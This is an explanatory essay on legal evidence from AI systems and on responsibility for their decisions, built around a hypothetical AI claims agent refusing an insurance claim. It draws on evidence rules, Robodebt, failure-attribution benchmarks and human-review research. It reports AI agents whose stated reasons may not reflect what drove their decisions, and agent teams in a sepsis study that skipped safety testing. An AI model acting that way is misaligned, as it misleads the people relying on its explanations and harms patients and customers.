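American federal courts already test the reliability of expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Lawyers often call this the Daubert standard, after a 1993 Supreme Court case.

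The test also covers any AI tool the expert relies on. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes *Matter of Weber* (2024), in which an expert in a New York state court had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He couldn't remember his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. When the court repeatedly entered the same prompt into Copilot, it got a different value each time. It found no evidence that the tool was reliable and did not trust the expert's figures. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court excluded an expert who couldn't explain how one tool scored the importance of patents. The court also rejected his analysis using a second tool, which he did understand, because he had given its inputs equal weight without a reason.

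Rule 702 may not apply if no expert testifies. For example, a technician might run a facial recognition program and report a match without knowing how the program works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin argues that no existing rule squarely prevents such testimony.

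Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output offered without an expert, if a person giving the same evidence would have to meet them. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the committee's May 2026 revision, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

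In its draft note, the committee asks what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. It says the court should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how the system reaches them, although an expert could overcome this problem by describing the system's training and showing that it makes few errors. The committee also advises judges to consider warning juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

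### Objections to the rule

Critics disagree about whether the rule would do too little or too much. The American Bar Association thinks it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department agreed in a letter and predicted that the rule would create problems where there are now few. One witness at the committee's hearings searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, according to a statement in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. A search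 of published decisions would miss many of these cases, because defendants often plead guilty and judges may admit evidence without writing an opinion.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raised the opposite worry, that a rule allowing AI evidence without an expert would encourage parties to offer it that way. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026) reports. Her reply seems right about the earlier draft, and the revised draft does more to address the concern by normally requiring an expert.

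Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court. The committee thinks the rule is a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, which is impossible with AI. Bellin replies that the hearsay rules also contain many exceptions that can separate good evidence from bad. One rule lets a party use statements by its opponent's employees about their work. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, the customer could use the agent's working text against the insurer, but the insurer might not be able to use it in its own favour.

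Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee declined to send its revised draft out for another round of comment, and the body above it took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium, partly to ask whether it needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. The Canadian province of Ontario is still moving ahead, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that it expected to have the text of its draft civil rules in November.

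### Three exhibits from the claims agent

The insurer in the pneumonia case could offer the court the agent's log, the agent's explanation for the refusal, and a rerun of the claim. Each proves something different, and a lawyer who treats them all as "AI evidence" will probably challenge them on the wrong grounds.

A good log can prove that the agent retrieved the exclusion at 09:14 and had the medical records in its prompt before it sent the refusal, but not that the records were accurate or that the agent used them in its decision. The customer's lawyer would first ask who could have edited the log and whether anyone outside the insurer holds a hash of it. American rules let a qualified person authenticate computer output with a written certificate, but the other side can still argue that the output is wrong.

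The lawyer should also ask for the software's error reports and for complaints from other customers, the same kind of material that defendants in the Horizon cases needed. If the customer alleges that someone used AI to fabricate the log, a separate American draft rule, 901(c), which is also on hold, would require her to produce some evidence of fabrication. The insurer would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic.

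The agent's letter explaining the refusal proves what reason the insurer gave and when, which helps the customer if the insurer later changes its story. It is weak evidence of what caused the refusal, because the reasons a model states may not be what drove its decision. Feigenson and Carney, whose article the committee's agenda book quotes, argue that an explanation of AI evidence must have "fidelity", meaning that it reasonably represents what the system did. A lawyer could challenge the letter on this ground by having the claim run again without the fraud score to see whether the decision changes.

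The insurer might also offer the letter as proof that the cough contributed to the pneumonia. That is a medical opinion, and under Rule 707 the insurer would ordinarily need an expert to show that the agent could form such opinions reliably. It would be simpler to call a doctor, whom the customer could cross-examine.

If the insurer reruns the claim 100 times and the agent refuses it 95 times, the result is evidence of how the agent behaves under those conditions. It doesn't by itself prove what the agent did when it originally decided the claim, and the customer's lawyer would look for anything that had changed since, such as the model version.

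Selection is harder to detect. An insurer could run several sets of 100 with slightly different settings and show the court only the one that looks best. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on the settings and the number of runs beforehand and disclosing every result. Whoever runs the tests can then testify under oath and be cross-examined, though that person is the tester and not the decision-maker. The customer also needs to be able to run her own tests. The committee's draft note would have courts consider whether opponents have access to the system, but a provider that rents out its model may not want to give a customer's expert that access for a claim worth £4,200.

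## Who is responsible when no single person decided

A court can have good evidence of exactly what the insurer's AI agent did and still have no proof that anyone is to blame. A claims handler who refuses the pneumonia claim because she dislikes the customer is clearly to blame. But when the agent refuses it, everyone who built, bought or ran it can truthfully say that they never decided this claim.

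### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for what happened only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to have chosen differently. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied these conditions to machines. An operator is normally responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do and so control it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a person who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

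Matthias argued that machines that learn while in use create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over the machine's behaviour to be fairly held responsible for it. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thought society had to either accept the gap or give up these machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

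Only part of this argument applies to the claims agent, because the agent doesn't normally learn from one claim to the next. But Matthias also pointed out that people can't look up what a neural network has learnt and can only test how it responds. This does apply to the agent, so the insurer couldn't have found out from any manual that "puffer" and "inhaler" would lead to different decisions.

### Four gaps in one refusal

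Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers four different things, and that AI can weaken each separately. The table applies all four to the refused claim.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Possible gap in the pneumonia claim |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Nobody at the insurer knew that the agent would misjudge the cough |
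| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain her reasons and actions to others | The employee who answers the customer's call can't say why one inhaler counted |
| Public accountability | The duty of public officials to explain themselves to a public forum | None for a private insurer, but a state scheme might rely on a contractor whose work outsiders can't examine |
| Active responsibility | The duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals | The engineers track speed and cost, and nobody counts wrongful refusals |

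An insurer can do much to narrow the second and fourth gaps. The employee could use the log and a few reruns to find out what made the difference and tell the customer. Before any harm occurs, the firm can also make someone responsible for wrongful refusals. The culpability gap is harder to close because no record can change what people knew at the time.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately escape blame will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that angry people may blame a scapegoat, who could easily be the employee supervising the system. Compensation is less of a concern here than after a car crash, because what the insurer owes under the policy doesn't depend on blame.

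### The people who chose to use the agent

Critics reply that the responsibility gap is mostly an illusion. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes the view that algorithms, however complex or autonomous, are just human tools, so responsibility stays with people. On this view, even if no person decided to refuse a particular claim, someone decided to let the agent refuse claims and is responsible for that decision.

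Suppose the claims director's tests show that the agent wrongly refuses 1% of claims, and she has it decide 10,000 claims a year. She can expect about 100 wrongful refusals. Not knowing which customers they will affect is a poor excuse, because she knew the risk and had full control over whether to take it. If she also made refusals hard to challenge, those customers could fairly blame her. A director who never tested the agent would be in a worse position, because she chose not to find out how often it was wrong.

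Matthias accepted a version of this point. He wrote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but that this was different from being responsible for a particular failure. He added that there might have been no safer system to choose. An insurer usually can't make that argument, because it could have kept its claims handlers, although they make mistakes too.

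The critics' reply is weaker when careful people would have missed the error. If the director tested thousands of claims, varied the wording and consulted doctors, and the agent still wrongly refused a claim for an unfamiliar brand of inhaler, blaming her would set a standard that hardly any manager could meet. She would still have to explain and correct the refusal. Nyholm and Lang, writing about healthcare AI, propose that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harm even when they are not strictly to blame for it. An insurer could do this by naming a director who answers for every automated refusal. But the firm has most reason to withdraw such a voluntary promise when the harm is large.

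### Many hands, and decisions without owners

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that, even without AI, bureaucracies and companies have long produced culpability gaps, or outcomes with no culprit. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

Suppose only people handle the pneumonia claim. A product manager wrote the exclusion to cover any respiratory condition in the last five years. The head of claims set a target of twenty files a day. A doctor on the medical team, asked by email whether a persistent cough can make pneumonia more likely, replied that it can. The handler followed the guidance. Each can defend their own part, but the customer may still receive a refusal that nobody would have issued after looking at the whole case. Even an investigator who could read all four minds might find no one who meant to treat her unfairly or knew it was happening.

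The economist Dan Davies argues in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) that organisations often arrange for no single person to decide because it suits them. He calls this an "accountability sink", in which a rule or procedure makes the decision so that no identifiable person is responsible for it. For example, an airline passenger who loses her seat on an overbooked flight complains to gate staff who can't change the policy or pass her complaint to the people who can. She has nobody to hold to account, and the airline doesn't learn that its policy is causing trouble. Davies's rule of thumb is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

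An AI claims agent could be a very effective accountability sink. The employee on the phone can't overrule it, and the director may see only monthly totals. But it has an advantage over the four people in the example, because much of its behaviour depends on one prompt, which somebody wrote and can rewrite. The insurer's main concern should be whether complaints reach that person.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a harmful decision can last without anyone taking responsibility for it, and how investigators can later find the people behind it. The scheme used no AI, and its central calculation was a division.

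Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what each employer had paid them over a year or another long period. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the two records, asked people to explain any discrepancy, and often treated the tax office's figure as if the person had earned it evenly over the period. Staff had previously done more of the checking themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. The new scheme left most of that work to recipients, who sometimes had to find payslips several years old.

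Suppose a woman has no work for half the year and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight, all of which she is entitled to. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 in the other half. The system spreads that income evenly over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it would wrongly calculate that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, for a total debt of A$5,850.

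In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Two young men took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts, and their mothers later gave evidence about the scheme.

The scheme had no legal basis. Payments depended by law on the recipient's income in each fortnight, so a yearly average could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. Government lawyers warned of the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging did not establish a debt, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. A law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, in advice that the Department of Social Services left in draft. The government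 conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

The royal commission of 2022–23, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel people to hand over documents and testify. It collected more than 900,000 documents and heard over 100 witnesses. Much of its work was comparing successive versions of the same advice. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it would not. Holmes could then ask who had drafted each version, who had read it and what they knew.

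Morrison, who later became prime minister, testified that officials had told him that averaging was an established practice. Holmes rejected that evidence and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice on legislation had changed. Morrison rejects her findings against him. Holmes also criticised senior officials, including the former head of the Department of Human Services, for doing too little when they learnt of the legal problem.

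Consequences for individuals came slowly. Holmes referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of her report. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not penalise those who had left the service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how the commission's head had handled a conflict of interest.

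Matthias's argument doesn't explain Robodebt, because anyone could have predicted what the calculation would do. Many people knew part of the problem, but everyone who understood it either lacked the power to stop the scheme or didn't use it. The debt records alone could not have revealed this, because they show what the rule did to each recipient. The evidence about who had ignored or dropped the legal advice was in emails, drafts and testimony. An insurer that keeps a perfect log of its agent would have the same gap in its evidence unless it also kept the test reports, the minutes of the meeting that approved the agent, and the emails about early complaints.

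### Tracing a failure through several agents

When several AI agents share a task and it fails, a narrower problem is to find which agent and which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well language models can do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

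A model that read the whole log at once did best at finding the agent (53.5% accuracy), and a model that read one step at a time did best at finding the step (14.2%). The score for finding the step is hardly better than guessing, since a step chosen at random would be right about 11.6% of the time. On the longest logs, of around 100 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

Newer methods do much better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace the information behind a wrong answer back through the log. They mark where an error entered, was passed on or was corrected, then ask a model which single repair would have prevented the failure. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to recognise decisive steps from a language model's internal activity as it processes the log.

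| Method | Agent found, hand-built system | Agent found, generated systems | Step found, hand-built system | Step found, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log (2025) | 53.4% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o reads step by step (2025) | 32.8% | 26.0% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna reads step by step (2026) | Not reported | Not reported | 19.0% | 32.0% |
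| Liao and colleagues (2026) | 74.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | Not reported | Not reported | 33.3% | 45.4% |

The method of Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, the same model as in the 2025 tests, so the improvement came from a better procedure. Even so, it missed the decisive step at least half the time, which makes it too unreliable for telling one customer which agent caused her refusal. An insurer with four hundred suspect refusals could still learn which agent to fix first, because Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often across the hand-built system's logs.

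### Scores that overstate diagnosis

Jin and colleagues also report that ReCast found the faulty step in 91.4% of cases on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. This score may not show that the method can diagnose failures, because the benchmark's creators made each failure by inserting an error into a run, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the insertion can leave traces. In one of the benchmark's agent systems, the written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in nearly every run, so always choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning after the error.

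A simple word-counting program that judged each step's reasoning separately found 95–100% of the errors in that system and one other. The two systems supply more than half of the benchmark's text runs. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast. It may rely on better evidence, but a high score on this benchmark can't show that it does.

Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what "decisive" means. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines runs in which agents failed by leaving something undone. The labels usually mark the point where the agent gave up, so always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of runs. On another set, a model judging the runs scored 41%, then 85% once the researchers told it that the decisive step was where the agent gave up. People disagree in the same way about whether to blame the doctor's vague email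 or the handler who stopped asking questions.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a diagnosis works instead of relying on labels. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the action taken there, and let the same agent continue five times. They also repeat the original action five times to check whether the agent would have recovered anyway. If the replacement leads to success in four of five runs and the original action in none, the diagnosis scores 80 points. On 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, the best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably. For five of the failures, no model produced a successful diagnosis. A good score shows where someone could have prevented the failure, which may not be where it began.

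Looking for a single culprit fails when an outcome has two sufficient causes. Suppose a document-reading agent wrongly reports a lung disease and a fraud agent wrongly reports a forged bill, and either report alone would have led to a refusal. Correcting only one report would still leave a refusal, so neither counts as a decisive error under the Who&When definition. Du and Chen use a graded measure that gives each agent a responsibility of one half here. It can also count an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a required halt. Their system reports separately whether an agent broke a duty and whether the breach made a difference, because an agent can break a rule without affecting the outcome. They intend the result to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it.

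### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Dividing work among agents can also make failures more likely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, each with its own part of the program.

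The teams' programs usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable ones. When the task was a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An insurer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's record on a different task.

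The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 psychology experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of people who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure sought help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. The AI teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. Across all five models, single agents caught an estimated 24 points more sepsis than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

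That estimate depends on another model, which read the transcripts and recorded what each agent did. That model had access to each run's outcome, so hindsight may have influenced which behaviours it recorded, although it had to quote evidence for each one. The three behaviours also explained less of the gap in the recommender task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. In the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close it either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 points, though the effect varied between models. The most reliable arrangement, which raised the share by 32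 points, combined a lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The lead seems to have restored the missing checks, while the document made the agents more cautious without making them test more. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may respond differently.

An insurer might have one agent read the medical records, another read the policy terms and a third write the letter, and find that none of them checks whether a doctor has reviewed the claim. A lead agent with authority to stop any letter could do that check. But naming a lead agent does nothing to close the culpability gap, so the insurer would still need an employee who sees the complaints about the lead's decisions and has the power to change its instructions.

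## Whether human approval makes a person answerable

If nobody at the insurer decided a particular claim, one remedy is to require human approval, where the AI agent proposes a decision and a person must confirm it before it takes effect. In the pneumonia case, the agent would draft the refusal, an employee would click "approve", and the software would send the letter. The record would show that a named person refused the claim at 14:32.

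That is true in a narrow sense, because the letter would not have gone out without the employee's click. Whether she really decided anything depends on what she could do before clicking. She needed access to the file and time to read it, because the agent's summary might have left out a fact that would have changed her mind. She also needed to know enough about insurance and medicine to notice that one inhaler is weak evidence of a respiratory condition.

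A reviewer must also be free to reject an AI system's decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has said that reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An employee whose manager treats every override as a delay has formal authority to override the system but is not free to use it.

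### Seventy-two seconds a case

Suppose the insurer gives one reviewer 400 cases in an eight-hour day. She has

8 × 60 × 60 / 400 = 72 seconds

for each, without breaks. That may be plenty for a lost suitcase with a receipt. For the pneumonia claim, it is enough to read the letter and perhaps the exclusion, but not the hospital report and five years of medical records.

If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can manage 48 cases a day, and the insurer needs nine reviewers for the 400. It might need about as many people to decide the claims without an agent, so a firm that bought the agent to save money will be tempted to shorten the check. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, made a similar point about people who review bans on Gmail accounts. He told the Financial Times that they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Ford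 School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

People also check less carefully when a machine has already suggested an answer, so more time would not solve everything. This tendency is called automation bias. In an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and they knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students who had it followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases.

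Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead experts too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

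Language models give reasons with their suggestions, which may make a bad suggestion more convincing. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group saw advice without errors and scored 85% on average. The other saw advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73% on average. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training might not protect claims reviewers either.

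People also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. Doctors with access probably scored lower than the model partly because they asked it poor questions, not only because they rejected its answers.

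American bail hearings provide more direct evidence, because an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial and a judge can overrule it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in 2023 that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. An insurer would want reviewers like the 10%, but it can't identify them without measuring how their overrides turn out.

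A reviewer can therefore make an accurate agent less accurate. Suppose the agent gets 4 of its 400 cases wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them, leaving 1.6 errors on average. If she also wrongly reverses 1% of the 396 correct proposals, she adds about 4 errors, for a total of about 5.6. Her review reduces the number of errors here only if she wrongly reverses fewer than about 0.6% of the correct proposals. The insurer might still accept more errors overall if hers mostly meant paying claims it didn't owe, since wrongful refusals do more harm to customers.

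### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer's name is on the record, however little she can do. If something goes wrong, she may become what the anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, called a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails although she had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation for working properly, even if nobody intends this.

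One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and the reading operators used instead was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog when the accident began.

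Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning came back on. Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover, but she objects to accounts that leave out the sensors, the design of the controls and the pilots' lack of practice.

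Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display wrongly indicated that no dose had been delivered. By the time the public heard of the fault, investigators had traced it to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a well-publicised accident, and that what the operator could see matters. An employee who approves refusals is more exposed to blame than the technicians were, because she could see the claim file on her screen.

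### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

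| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but never identifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver would have her in view |
| 1.2 | The system calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
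| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The system kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. Tests suggested that Volvo's braking would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

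The operator seemed to have what a reviewer needs. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she could take over at any moment. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin reacting, which was probably enough. But phone records showed that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and video showed her looking down for nearly a third of the trip.

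The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also treated her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that rarely fails and become worse at noticing its failures as it improves. Uber had recently removed the second employee from each car, and its managers rarely looked at the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability.

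Only the operator faced a criminal case. Prosecutors in the county where the crash happened had previously worked with Uber, so another Arizona county reviewed the evidence first. In a letter to them, the second county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. Vasquez was later charged with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

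Elish, writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, suggested the case as a possible moral crumple zone. It fits her idea only in part. Unlike the Therac technicians, Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death, and it is fair to ask her to answer for watching her phone. But she could not answer for Uber's choices, such as the braking delay and having her work alone. Managers also had good reason to expect that some operators would stop paying attention, having caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy in the ten months or so before the crash.

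A claims reviewer has a similarly dull task. If the agent is right 99% of the time, she will approve a long run of correct proposals before she sees a wrong one. She may stop reading carefully even if she has ten minutes to review each one.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

The EU and the UK both have legal tests for human involvement, but the tests serve different purposes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a design rule. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

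Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Neither article limits how many cases an overseer may handle. The trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent it. Like the Act's logging duties, these oversight requirements do not apply yet.

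Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of a person from their data. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or do not count.

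The ICO published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. According to Stevens & Bolton, under the draft, reviewers should understand the system's output and have real power to change the result. In *AdTech 3.0*, a November report on online advertising, the ICO (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Under its earlier, blunter advice on rubber-stamping, the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

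By that standard, spending 72 seconds on the pneumonia claim would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. The hurried reviewer would easily pass that test, because she has the opportunity even if she can't make good use of it.

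The UK test also gives firms an incentive to argue that a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. The tighter limits on health data apply only to solely automated decisions, and ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that the same is true of the customer's right to human intervention. An insurer that persuades the regulator its reviewer was meaningfully involved therefore avoids both, and the customer loses a safeguard even if the review did nothing for her.

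The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that employers often relied on these tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

### Testing the reviewers as well as the agent

Green (2021) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws in the policies themselves. People mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to a person who is supposed to catch the errors. Green recommends that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

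The experiments support the first criticism, at least for a person who confirms one suggestion after another, but they don't show that every form of review fails. A reviewer could instead reach her own view before she sees the agent's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs of this kind made people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, although participants liked these designs less. The method takes longer, so an insurer could hardly use it for every claim.

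Selective review gives the reviewer more time for each claim. If the agent refuses 60 of the 400 claims and she reads only those, she has eight minutes for each. The insurer could also send her claims that involve a disputed medical exclusion or a large sum. It should be wary of letting the agent choose claims by its own stated confidence, since the agent may be confidently wrong. Checking a small random sample of the remaining claims would help reveal errors that the selection rule misses, including payments the insurer should not have made.

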